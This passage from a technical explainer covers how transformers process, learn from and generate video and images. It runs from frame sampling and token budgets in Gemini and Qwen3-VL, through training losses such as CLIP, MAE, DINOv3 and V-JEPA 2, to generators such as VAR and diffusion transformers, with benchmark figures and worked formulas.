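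Longer windows improved accuracy only slightly. A window spanning all 16 time steps gave 79.1% on Kinetics, one of 8 steps gave 78.8% with 17% less computation, and one of 4 gave 78.6%. Removing the shift in time lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Within the windows, joint attention reached 78.8%, compared with 78.5% for attention divided into space and time, and used fewer parameters. Liu and colleagues did not reproduce ViViT's finding about starting weights, as the averaged and middle-frame versions both reached 78.8%.

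The largest Video Swin model reached 84.9% on Kinetics, compared with 84.8% for the largest ViViT. It had less than a third of the parameters and used about a twentieth of the pretraining images. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes Swin's windows as a widely adopted design of 2021 to 2023. *A Simple Recipe for Contrastively Pre-training Video-First Encoders Beyond 16 Frames* (2023) points out that joint attention adds no parameters to an image transformer, which makes it easier to adapt an image model to video. This advantage helps explain why joint attention remained in use.

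### How much the order of frames mattered

The same experiments show that a video score can depend very little on changes over time. When attention was restricted to single frames, TimeSformer's score fell by only 1.1 points on Kinetics, where many of the 400 actions can be recognised from the scene, as swimming can from a pool. On Something-Something, its score fell by 22.9 points.

A second experiment tested how much accuracy depends on knowing the order of the frames, rather than just having several. Bertasius and colleagues trained TimeSformer with position vectors for space but not time. Because TimeSformer has no causal mask, it received all the frames but not their order. Removing the time vectors lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 77.8% on Kinetics and from 59.5% to 52.5% on Something-Something.

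Pretraining on more photographs did not help TimeSformer recognise motion either. Using ImageNet-21k instead of the smaller ImageNet raised its Kinetics score from 75.8% to 78.0%, but left its Something-Something score at 59.5%. A forecast of progress in video based on Kinetics would largely have been a forecast of progress in recognising still images. Arnab and colleagues also noted that, among earlier methods, those that did better on Kinetics tended to do worse on Something-Something.

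### How current models read an hour of video

These networks assigned one label to a clip of a few seconds. A multimodal model has to answer open-ended questions about a lecture or a film, and it usually converts sampled frames into tokens and adds them to the language model's input. This resembles ViViT's factorised encoder with the language model replacing the temporal transformer, but each frame contributes many tokens instead of one vector.

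An hour of video at 25 frames per second has 90,000 frames. At 196 patches each, that makes 17.6 million tokens, far beyond the context window (the longest sequence a model accepts) of the systems described here. The first way to reduce the count is to skip most frames. Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, according to Google's documentation, *Video understanding*, which would discard 24 of every 25 frames of this video. Each sampled frame takes 66 tokens at low resolution, the default, or 258 at high resolution, and sound adds 32 tokens per second.

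Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models also merge tokens. According to *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how models locate events in video, Qwen2.5-VL fuses every two consecutive frames as it cuts them into patches, so the patches are again tubelets. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a second merge, in which a small network compresses each two-by-two group of the encoder's output vectors into one token. Qwen3-VL has a context window of 262,144 tokens, so an hour of video can take up at most that many.

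| How the model reads the video | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame, 196 patches each, no sound | 4,900 | 17,640,000 |
| Gemini, high resolution, with sound | 290 | 1,044,000 |
| Gemini, low resolution, with sound | 98 | 352,800 |
| Qwen3-VL, if the hour fills its whole window | 73 | 262,144 |

The Gemini rows leave out time stamps and other metadata, and Google rounds the rates to 300 and 100 tokens per second. At those rates, a window of a million tokens holds about one hour of video at high resolution or three hours at low resolution, which matches the limits Google gives.

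A fixed context window forces a trade-off between the number of frames and their resolution. If Qwen3-VL reads an hour of video at two frames per second, the rate used in *TimeLens*, and fuses the frames in pairs, each second gets at most 73 tokens. That corresponds to about 290 patches before the two-by-two merge, or a grid of 17 by 17. For a two-hour video, the longest in the model's fine-tuning data, the grid shrinks to 12 by 12. The same model may therefore be able to read small print in a frame from a short clip but not from a long one. During pretraining, the Qwen team varied the frame rate and the maximum number of frames with sequence length to avoid either too few frames or too little detail.

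The limit also means that progress in handling long text can carry over to video. Qwen3-VL's long-context training mixed long documents with long videos, and any method that lengthens the context window makes room for more of both. The length of video that a model accepts is therefore weak evidence of how well it follows events, and video length may be a poor measure of difficulty.

Since 2026, some models have also been able to select which parts of a video to load. In Google's agentic mode, a Gemini model first processes part of the transcript or a few frames, then retrieves the sections it needs and adjusts the frame rate and resolution. TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation, dates this mode's separate token rules to 1 September. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and about 7% higher quality on long videos. However, PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis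 tokens* notes that these figures come from different benchmarks, and that the benchmark with the largest saving had the smallest gain in accuracy. With an 88% saving, an hour of low-resolution video would take around 42,000 tokens. Because token use in this mode varies with the question, a video's length no longer determines how many tokens are needed to analyse it.

### Marking the time

When a model skips frames, the order of the remaining frames does not show how much time passed between them. The older Qwen models handle this with rotary positions that include a time coordinate as well as each patch's row and column. Qwen2.5-VL based the time coordinate on actual elapsed time. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a related model that also processes sound, defines one unit of the coordinate as 80 milliseconds.

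An hour of video then spans 45,000 units, but sampling one frame per second uses only 3,600 of them. The Qwen3-VL team found that such large, sparse position numbers weakened the model's understanding of long videos, and that training the model to use them required examples at many frame rates. Qwen3-VL instead puts the time into the sequence as text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. This uses a few more tokens, but lets the model apply what it has already learned about written times. Gemini's default mode also adds a timestamp every second.

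Qwen3-VL also changed the rotary positions. Qwen2-VL had assigned separate blocks of number pairs to time, height and width. Because the speed of rotation varies along the vector, each coordinate got only part of the range of speeds, which other studies linked to worse results on long videos. Qwen3-VL interleaves the three coordinates, so that each has fast rotations for fine distinctions and slow ones for long distances.

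### What sampling loses

At one frame per second, an event lasting a fifth of a second has a one-in-five chance of being captured in a frame. Even if it is, a single frame may not show which way anything was moving. A wheel that turns exactly once a second looks stationary. Google warns that its default rate may miss details in rapid motion or quick scene changes, and recommends the fixed-rate mode over agentic mode when every frame matters. Users can raise the rate, but at 25 frames per second and low resolution, with sound, a million tokens cover only about ten minutes of video. Agentic mode can raise the rate for selected stretches only, which helps if the transcript or the first few frames indicate where to look.

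Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, tested what extra frames contribute in three families of open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Rahman picked out questions that a model answered correctly from the full set of sampled frames but not from one frame. On these questions, accuracy rose steadily as frames were added, while on the rest it stayed flat from the first frame. Some of the rise follows from how Rahman chose the questions, since the model had to fail with one frame and succeed with the full set. But the steadiness of the rise still suggests that leaving out each frame loses some correct answers. The test used short clips and did not isolate fast motion, so it doesn't show how often a model misses brief events in an hour-long recording.

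### Whether current models use the order of frames

Rahman also revisited the older question about frame order, using multiple-choice tests designed to require it. The table gives Qwen3-VL's results on one of these tests, TempCompass. The first column of numbers is the gain from using all the sampled frames instead of one, and the second is the gain from using them in the right order instead of shuffled.

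| Subject of the question | Gain from more frames, points | Gain from correct order, points |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an object's appearance | 52 | 37 |
| Order of events | 21 | 30 |
| Direction of motion | 19 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 1 |
| Type of action | 5 | 1 |

For the order of events, the second gain is larger because the single frame was the first frame, which shows what came first. Recognising an action still requires hardly any video, as on Kinetics in 2021. Models answered about half of the action questions correctly from blank frames, compared with the 29% expected from guessing.

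To find out where a model gets the order of frames from, Rahman played frames backwards but kept their original position numbers, so the pixels and the position numbers indicated opposite directions. On questions about which way something moved, with four options, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL chose the direction shown by the pixels 65% of the time and the opposite direction 5% of the time. Molmo2, an open model of the same size, chose the direction shown by the pixels 8% of the time and the opposite direction 67% of the time. When the position numbers matched the backward frames, Molmo2 chose the direction shown 60% of the time, so it could process backward motion. On ordinary tests, the two models gain about equally from extra frames.

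The causal mask may be part of the explanation. Qwen3-VL has one, so later frames draw on earlier ones, and their order in the sequence shows their order in time. In Molmo2, all image tokens can draw on one another, which leaves the position numbers as the main guide to frame order. But PerceptionLM, which has a causal mask and the same kind of positions as Molmo2, falls between the two, so the mask can't be the only cause. The conflict is artificial, and Rahman does not treat it as an estimate of how often models fail on normal video.

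A simpler test reverses the video itself, without altering positions. The same Qwen3-VL model scored 56% on 95 reversed clips, compared with 79% on the originals. Three quarters of its errors were the answer that would have been right for the forward version, about twice the share expected from random mistakes. When a construction time-lapse ran backwards, so that a building came down, models described it as going up. Knowing how events usually unfold helps a model fill the gaps between sampled frames, but this knowledge is least reliable when something unusual happens. It can also raise a benchmark score without any improvement in perception.

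## What vision transformers are trained to predict

The training loss determines what a vision transformer learns and how much data it can learn from. Datasets with carefully checked labels contain millions of photographs, while the web has billions of captioned photographs and far more images and video with no useful text. A loss that works on unlabelled video therefore gives developers much more training data than one that needs labels. To compare encoders trained with different losses, researchers usually freeze each encoder and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its outputs. The probe's accuracy shows how much useful information those outputs contain.

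### Class labels

The original ViT learned from labels. In one training step, the network receives a photograph of, say, a beagle and turns its class token into a probability for each class. The loss has the same form as a text model's, with the right class in place of the next token:

L = −log p(beagle)

With 1,000 classes, an untrained network assigns each one a probability of about 0.001, so its loss is about 6.9. Each label carries at most ten bits of information, and the loss does not directly reward the network for tracing a dog's outline or representing the grass behind it.

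The resulting features are very good for recognising objects. *DINOv3* lists 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet for a probe on ViT-22B. Google trained this 22-billion-parameter network on up to 4 billion labelled images, and few developers have a labelled collection that large.

### Captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from photographs and the text that accompanies them on the web. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. In each step, the two encoders process a batch of n pairs and produce one vector of length 1 for each image and each caption. Let sᵢⱼ be the dot product of image i with caption j. The contrastive loss is

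L = −(1/2n) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

where τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates high scores from low ones. The first term measures how well the model picks the right caption for an image, and the second how well it picks the right image for a caption.

Suppose a batch has three photograph-caption pairs, one each for a beagle, a bus and a bowl of soup. The beagle photograph scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the other two, and τ is 0.1. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, so the right caption gets a probability of 0.79 and the first term contributes a loss of 0.24. Meta's Perception Encoder, a later model of this kind, used batches of about 131,000 pairs. If all the wrong captions in such a batch scored 0.1, the same photograph would have a loss of 9.8. A batch that large also contains other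 dogs, so the encoders have to learn finer distinctions than the one between a dog and a bus.

Google's SigLIP replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pairing of an image with a caption. The loss for each pair is −log σ(z(ts + b)), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, s is the similarity between the image and caption embeddings, and t and b are learned. SigLIP 2 (2025) adds other objectives, including forms of the masked training and self-distillation described below. Google trained it on more than 40 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats.

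A model trained this way can classify images without a probe. The user writes a caption for each class, and the model picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. Caption training also produces features that work well with language models, and most chat models use encoders trained this way. But captions rarely describe where things are, and the contrastive loss uses only one vector per image, so the vectors for individual patches tend to be less precise.

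### Hidden patches

Masked training needs no text. The masked autoencoder (MAE), which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021, hides 75% of an image's patches and learns to fill them in. With 196 patches, a training step removes 147 at random and gives the encoder the remaining 49. A smaller transformer, the decoder, receives the 49 output vectors along with a learned placeholder for each gap, and predicts the 768 pixel values of every missing patch. The loss is the average squared error over M, the set of hidden patches:

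L = (1/|M|) Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖², for i in M

Here x̂ᵢ is the prediction and xᵢ the true patch. Developers discard the decoder after training. The method also takes less compute, since the encoder compares 49² = 2,401 pairs of tokens per head instead of 38,416.

The task remains solvable because neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble one another. A patch away from the border has eight neighbours, and with 75% of patches hidden at random, there is about a 90% chance that at least one neighbour stays visible. If only a few patches were missing, the network could do well by extending nearby colours and edges. With most of them missing, it helps to recognise from an ear and a paw that the picture shows a dog. BERT, a text model that learned by filling in missing words, hid only about 15% of them, since a word is much harder to guess from its neighbours than a patch of sky. Some hidden content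 can't be predicted exactly. If nothing visible indicates the lettering on a hidden sign, no network can work it out, and the best prediction under squared error is a blur.

Video is even more repetitive than still images. VideoMAE hides 90% to 95% of a clip, and *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes et al., 2026) explains why it matters which parts are hidden. A 16-frame clip cut into tubelets two frames deep has eight time steps of 196 tokens each. If 90% of the tokens are hidden at random, any given position has a 57% chance of being visible in at least one time step. In a scene where little moves, the network could then copy more than half the picture from other frames. VideoMAE therefore hides the same positions in every frame. Removing 176 of the 196 positions leaves 160 of the 1,568 tokens, and the hidden positions are not visible in any frame.

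Kuhn and colleagues also measured redundancy without any reconstruction. Their encoder, LeVJEPA, learns to give similar vectors to different crops of the same clip, and training discards a random share of the tokens. A probe's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 33.9% when training used every token to 47.6% when it discarded 95% of them. A twentieth of the tokens was evidently enough to identify what a clip showed, and discarding the rest seems to have made the encoder more robust. But on Something-Something, the test of motion, accuracy fell once training discarded more than 30% of the tokens, although longer training largely made up the loss. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that motion depends on matching things across frames, which is harder with sparse tokens. So a large number of visual tokens may add little information about appearance but still contain information about motion that the model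 needs. It is therefore risky to compare the sizes of video and text datasets by counting tokens.

MAE gives a network a good start for fine-tuning, but its frozen features are less versatile. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong et al., 2025) compared MAE models with self-distilled models trained on the same 2 billion web images. When connected to a language model, the MAE encoders did better at every encoder size on questions about charts and printed text, but worse on other kinds of question. This may be because predicting pixels preserves the shapes of letters that other objectives blur.

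### Features instead of pixels

A pixel loss penalises errors in details that are impossible to predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each leaf on a tree. The alternative is to predict a vector that describes the hidden part. But the network must learn the vectors too, and it could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same one, a failure called collapse.

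DINO, Meta's family of image encoders, avoids collapse through self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's own. In one DINOv3 training step, each photograph yields two large crops and eight small ones. The teacher processes the large crops and the student processes all ten. Both turn the class token into probabilities over about 256,000 learned categories that have no names, and the loss is

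L = −Σₖ p_teacher(k) · log p_student(k)

If a small crop shows only the beagle's ear, the student has to infer from the ear what the teacher inferred from most of the dog. A second loss does the same for single patches that are hidden from the student but visible to the teacher. A third loss spreads apart the vectors in a batch, and a balancing step stops the teacher from putting every image in the same category.

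DINOv3, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned from images alone. Training without labels made billions more images available, but using them well required careful selection. Meta started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selected 1.689 billion for balanced coverage of visual concepts. It also added images similar to those in existing research datasets, and some of the datasets themselves. One training step in ten used only ImageNet pictures, without their labels. In shorter trial runs, a model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 70.1% on a test of plant and animal species, compared with 87.0% for one trained on the final mixture.

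Longer training also had an unexpected cost. After about 200,000 steps, accuracy on ImageNet kept rising while segmentation got worse. The patch vectors were becoming more like the class token and less specific to their own location. Meta's remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the similarities between patches with those from an earlier version of the network:

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

The rows of X_S are the student's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and the rows of X_G are those of the earlier network. Each product is a table of similarities between all pairs of patches, so the vectors can change as long as the similarities between them stay the same. With this loss, the segmentation score on the ADE20k test rose from 50.3 to 55.7 (out of 100, measuring the overlap between predicted and true regions). ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%, so it would not have revealed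 the decline or the repair on its own.

Later work suggests the best remedy is still unsettled. In a test on small models, *CODI* (2026) reports a segmentation score 2.9 points higher than Gram anchoring's, with fewer training steps. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the effects of Gram anchoring varied with the size of the network and the choice of earlier network.

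### Whether captions are necessary

DINOv3 nearly matches the best caption-trained encoders at recognising objects and far outperforms them on tasks that depend on detail. The table shows results from *DINOv3* for frozen encoders with simple linear probes. The last column instead tests how well the encoder finds other photographs of the same museum artwork. ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs of everyday objects. Lower is better for depth.

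| Encoder | Trained on | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUv2) | Finding the same artwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Labels | 89.5% | 74.3% | – | – | – |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 78.6% | 42.7 | 0.494 | 13.9 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | Images only | 85.9% | 69.7% | 42.7 | 0.466 | 35.2 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4% | 79.0% | 55.9 | 0.309 | 55.4 |

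The figures for ViT-22B come from a slightly different test procedure. Web-DINO, which used DINOv2's method, was also trained without captions, but its segmentation score is the same as SigLIP 2's. Leaving out captions is evidently not enough to produce good local features. DINOv3's selected data, longer training and Gram anchoring probably account for much of its lead.

These encoders differ in data as well as in training signal. Fan and colleagues controlled for the difference in data in the study that produced Web-DINO. They trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion image-text pairs from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's dataset, using CLIP's method on the pairs and DINOv2's on the images alone to produce the Web-DINO models. They then connected each frozen encoder to the same language model, fine-tuned the language model on the same examples, and tested the combination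 on 16 sets of questions about images. The CLIP models largely stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters. The Web-DINO models kept improving, and their average score was higher than CLIP's from 5 billion parameters up.

Encoders trained without language had been weakest at reading charts and printed text. With 2 billion parameters, Web-DINO scored 26.8 on questions about them, while CLIP scored 36.1. Fan and colleagues then trained Web-DINO only on the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the total number of examples the same. Its score rose to 40.4. This shows that much of the apparent need for captions was a need for images with writing in them. Captions may still help with reading charts, since CLIP was not trained on the same filtered data.

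Training on captions still seems to let a much smaller model score as well. The best Web-DINO, which has 7 billion parameters and processed 8 billion images in training, averaged 55.2 at a resolution of 224 pixels. A SigLIP 2 model trained on captions averaged 56.3 with about 400 million parameters, though it processed over five times as many images. SigLIP 2 kept its lead at higher resolution, with 62.0 at 384 pixels against Web-DINO's 59.9 at 518.

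Language also entered the experiment indirectly. MetaCLIP's developers had used captions to choose its images, Fan and colleagues used a vision-language model to find the charts, and every encoder was tested through a language model trained on questions and answers about images. In their joint training runs, Tong and colleagues found that text and raw video were not enough for answering questions about images, and that image-text pairs were essential. Meta likewise had to train a text encoder on captions before DINOv3 could match images to words. An encoder can thus learn visual features without captions, but a system needs some paired data to connect those features to language. A shortage of captioned images therefore need not stop progress in visual features, though it could slow progress in connecting them to language.

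### Predicting video, and planning with the predictions

V-JEPA applies feature prediction to video. The first version, described in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), used it as the only training signal. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, starts with a 16-frame clip, cuts it into tubelets and removes large blocks of them. The encoder E processes what remains, x. A smaller network P, the predictor, receives the result and a set of placeholders m that mark the missing positions. A teacher Ē, again a moving average, processes the whole clip y. The loss, computed only at the hidden positions, is

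L = ‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. If a hand moves toward a cup and the mask covers the cup, the predictor has to produce the teacher's vectors for that region, without having to draw every reflection on the glass.

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 models with up to 1 billion parameters on 22 million samples, including over a million hours of internet video. Increasing the data and model size brought steady but modest gains. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six tests by 1 point, and going from 300 million to 1 billion parameters raised it by 1.5 points.

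The features are strongest on motion. In the team's tests, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% on Something-Something, compared with 50.7% for DINOv2 and 49.9% for SigLIP 2, but it trailed SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, 85.1% to 88.0%. Its lead on motion depends heavily on the test procedure. *DINOv3* reports 75.4% for V-JEPA 2 and 70.2% for SigLIP 2 on Something-Something. Since the encoders were frozen, the difference must come from how each team prepared the frames and trained its probes. By comparing frames, a better probe may recover some of the motion information that an image encoder seems to lack.

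V-JEPA 2 can also predict features of future frames. In a test on cooking videos, a probe used these predictions to make five guesses about which action would start one second later. The correct action was among the five 39.7% of the time (averaged over actions), compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which used an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell when the action was further in the future.

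Such predictions can be used for control only if they account for how actions change the scene. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with records of the arm's position. Given the current frame and a possible movement, it predicts the features of the next frame. At each step, the system predicts the results of 800 candidate movements and refines the best ones over ten rounds to bring the predicted features close to those of a picture of the goal. The arm then makes one movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planning starts again.

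The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations. Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot episodes and was then fine-tuned on the full version of the same robot dataset.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
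| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

Planning with features was also faster than planning with generated video. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan with V-JEPA 2-AC and four minutes with Cosmos, a video generation model. No attempt to pick up and place an object succeeded with Cosmos.

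The robot had a lot of help in reaching these success rates. For picking and placing, it also received two pictures of intermediate stages, which may be why it did better than on grasping alone. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Prediction errors also build up over long plans. The system needed far more video than the 62 hours, since its encoder had first learned from over a million hours of other video. The result is still useful for forecasting robotics, because it suggests that ordinary video can replace part of the robot data, which is much harder to collect.

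V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, applies the loss to visible tokens as well as hidden ones, and at several depths of the encoder. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a grasping success rate 20 points higher than V-JEPA 2-AC's. The score on Something-Something, a motion-recognition benchmark, rose only from 77.3% to 77.7%, so the improvement in grasping probably comes more from precise local features than from a better general understanding of motion.

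It is less clear that predicting features beats predicting pixels. Kuhn and colleagues trained three methods on the same videos with the same compute. On Something-Something, VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels, scored 43.6%, against 42.5% for V-JEPA 2 and 40.4% for LeVJEPA, which both predict features. On ImageNet, LeVJEPA led with 61.0%, against 53.4% for VideoMAEv2 and 51.6% for V-JEPA 2. These were small models trained on a fraction of V-JEPA 2's usual data, so the order could change at full scale. *Rethinking JEPA* combines the two approaches by training a teacher to reconstruct pixels, freezing it, and then training a student to predict its features.

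The same experiments give some evidence of what video adds to still images. Kuhn and colleagues trained DINOv2 on single frames from the videos they used for LeVJEPA, again with equal compute. DINOv2 scored slightly higher than LeVJEPA on ImageNet (53.8% against 50.7%) but much lower on Something-Something (16.9% against 30.4%). The compute needed to learn from video is also falling. In a comparison with equal numbers of training examples, a mid-sized LeVJEPA came within a point of V-JEPA 2 on ImageNet using 4.8 exaFLOPs instead of 36.4. A forecast that assumed a given visual skill always takes the same amount of compute would have predicted this result too late, and the delay would have been as long as compute budgets take to grow more than sevenfold.

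## Generating images and video

When several contents could fit a hidden patch, the masked autoencoders of the previous section fill it with a blur. A generator must produce one of them. Transformers do this by building up an image over many steps, in one of two ways. An autoregressive model predicts a sequence of codes, as a text model predicts words. A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture or a clip. Since 2025, some researchers have argued that large video generators are also becoming general vision models, able to do tasks they weren't trained for.

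### Predicting codes

A text model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so using the same method for images requires a vocabulary of image parts. An image tokeniser supplies one. Tian, Jiang and colleagues, whose *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) introduced a generator named VAR, describe the usual design. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors. The tokeniser also has a codebook, a learned list of vectors (4,096 of them in VAR), and it replaces each vector f in the grid with the number of the nearest entry Z(v):

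q = the v for which ‖Z(v) − f‖ is smallest

A decoder looks up the entries and rebuilds the image. The training loss penalises differences between the original and rebuilt images, both in their pixels and in the features that another trained network computes from them. It also includes a penalty from a network that learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones.

For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the grid is 16 by 16. Each code takes 12 bits, so the image shrinks from about 1.57 million bits to 3,072, a factor of 512. The decoder can't restore every detail from these codes. If it can't reproduce small lettering, the generator can't draw it either, however well it predicts the codes.

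The transformer then learns the codes as if they were words, usually row by row from the top left:

p(x₁, …, x₂₅₆) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x₂₅₆ | x₁, …, x₂₅₅)

The loss is calculated the same way as a text model's. A model that gave all 4,096 codes equal probability would have a loss of 8.3. However, an image has no natural reading order. Tian and colleagues point out that each code depends on its neighbours on all sides, but the model predicts it from only the earlier codes. It can't fill in the top of a picture from the bottom, and it has to run 256 times to make one image.

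VAR predicts an image scale by scale instead. Its tokeniser shrinks the grid of vectors to a single cell and encodes that cell as one code. It then subtracts what this code accounts for, encodes the remainder on a slightly finer grid, and repeats this until the grid is 16 by 16. The transformer learns to predict each grid from all the coarser ones, producing every code in a grid at once. Generating an image therefore takes only ten runs of the network, although the image now has about 680 codes (inferred from the paper's training totals). The model samples the codes within a grid independently, so the coarser grids must determine anything that has to be consistent across distant parts of the picture.

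The standard measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the features that a trained recognition network computes for generated and real images, and lower is better. In a test that changed little except the order of prediction, FID fell from 18.65 for a code-by-code transformer to 5.22 for a slightly smaller VAR model, which took 1.3% as long to generate each image. A VAR model with 2 billion parameters reached 1.92, and discarding its poorer images lowered this to 1.73. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.78, so at this level a lower FID no longer shows that images look more real.

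Tian and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to generate an n by n grid grows as n⁶ for code-by-code prediction and n⁴ for VAR. They get n⁶ by assuming that the model recomputes every earlier comparison at each step. Storing earlier keys and values, as text generators do, would bring code-by-code prediction down to n⁴ too. VAR is faster mainly because it takes few steps and does much of its work in parallel.

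### Removing noise from latents

A diffusion transformer usually works on a compressed image too, but its latent consists of ordinary numbers rather than entries from a list. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the design, known as DiT. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, the encoder outputs a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 4,096 numbers in place of 196,608. DiT's largest model cuts this grid into 256 tokens, each a two by two patch of cells containing 16 numbers, and processes them much as a ViT does. Nearly all large image and video generators now work on latents, according to *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field.

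Many recent systems learn by flow matching, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two image generators that *AnyPhoto* (2026) gives as examples. Let z₀ be the latent of a training image, ε a grid of random noise of the same shape, and t a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the image and the noise:

zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The network v then learns to predict the direction from the image to the noise, called the velocity:

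L = E ‖v(zₜ, t, c) − (ε − z₀)‖²

E is the average over training images, noise and values of t, and c is the condition, such as a class label or a caption. *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025) describes this method for Wan2.1, an open video generator. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the condition, and outputs a grid of numbers with the same shape as the latent. The decoder turns the latent into pixels only at the end.

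Suppose one number in the latent is 2 and the noise for it is −1. At t = 0.75, the network receives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25, and the correct output is −1 − 2 = −3. Following this velocity back to t = 0 gives −0.25 + 0.75 × 3 = 2, the original number.

A generator has no original to recover, and many images could have produced the same noisy latent. Under squared error, the network's best prediction is the average over all of them, which at the start is a blur. The sampler therefore moves only a small distance Δt along the predicted path,

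z ← z − Δt · v(z, t, c)

and runs the network again. Each step rules out some of the possible images, so the next average is sharper. *StocBench* (2026), a study of how well generators reproduce random processes, notes that flow matching gives straighter paths than an older form of diffusion and so needs fewer steps. DiT itself used an older form, in which the network predicts the noise, and took 250 steps per image.

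Image quality depends heavily on how the network receives the conditioning information. Peebles and Xie used the noise level and class label to rescale the token vectors inside each block, and set the starting weights so that every block initially passed its input through unchanged. After 400,000 training steps, this model's FID was nearly half that of a version that received the same information as two extra tokens.

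Another large gain came from a change in sampling, called classifier-free guidance. The sampler runs the network with and without the condition and exaggerates the difference:

v(z, t, no condition) + s · [v(z, t, c) − v(z, t, no condition)]

DiT applies the same formula to its noise predictions. With s = 1.5, the FID of the largest model, DiT-XL/2, fell from 9.62 to 2.27. The share of real photographs that the model could match also fell, from 0.67 to 0.57, which means that its images covered less of the variety of real photographs. The fourfold improvement in FID came from a change in sampling, so a forecast based on training compute would have missed it.

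### Space-time patches

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on the Sora model, applied the diffusion transformer to video. A compression network shrinks a clip in both time and space, and patches of the resulting latent become tokens. A still image is a clip with one frame, so the same model can train on images and video. The size of the initial grid of noise determines the length and shape of a new video, so the user can choose both.

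Wan2.1 shows how many tokens this takes. According to *Wan* (2025), its encoder shrinks a clip by a factor of four in time and eight in both width and height, with 16 numbers per cell. The first frame shrinks only in space. Each patch covers two by two cells at one time step, so a clip of 1 + T frames gives

N = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

tokens. An 81-frame clip of 1,280 by 720 pixels, which lasts about five seconds at 16 frames per second, makes 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens. If every token draws on every other, each head compares 5.7 billion pairs per layer, and the sampler repeats this at every step. The caption enters through a separate attention step, in which the video tokens draw on vectors from a text encoder.

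In this basic design, the network removes noise from all the frames together, rather than finishing one frame before starting the next. This matters for the claim that video models reason frame by frame.

### What more compute buys

Peebles and Xie trained twelve models, one for each combination of four network sizes and three latent patch sizes (8, 4 and 2 cells a side). FID correlated more closely with the computation in one run of the network than with the number of parameters. For example, a small model with patches of 2 and a model about four times as large with patches of 4 used similar amounts of computation and had similar FIDs. The same pattern appeared in ViTs for recognition.

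Extra sampling steps did not make up for a smaller network. DiT-L/2, the second-largest model, had an FID of 25.9 with 1,000 steps and 80.7 trillion operations per image. DiT-XL/2 reached a better FID of 23.7 with 128 steps and 15.2 trillion operations. Longer training also brought diminishing returns. Tripling the training of DiT-XL/2 lowered its FID with guidance from 2.55 to 2.27.

Later models improved far more at nearly the same cost per run. These figures come from *PixelDiT* (2025), which counts multiplications and additions separately:

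| Model | Works on | Billions of operations per run | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Latents | 238 | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Latents | 238 | 2.06 |
| RAE | Latents | 292 | 1.13 |
| PixelDiT-XL | Pixels | 311 | 1.61 |

RAE halved DiT's FID with 23% more computation per run. It also put diffusion back ahead of VAR, which had briefly led. PixelDiT comes close to RAE without using latents, so compressing images into latents may be useful but not necessary.

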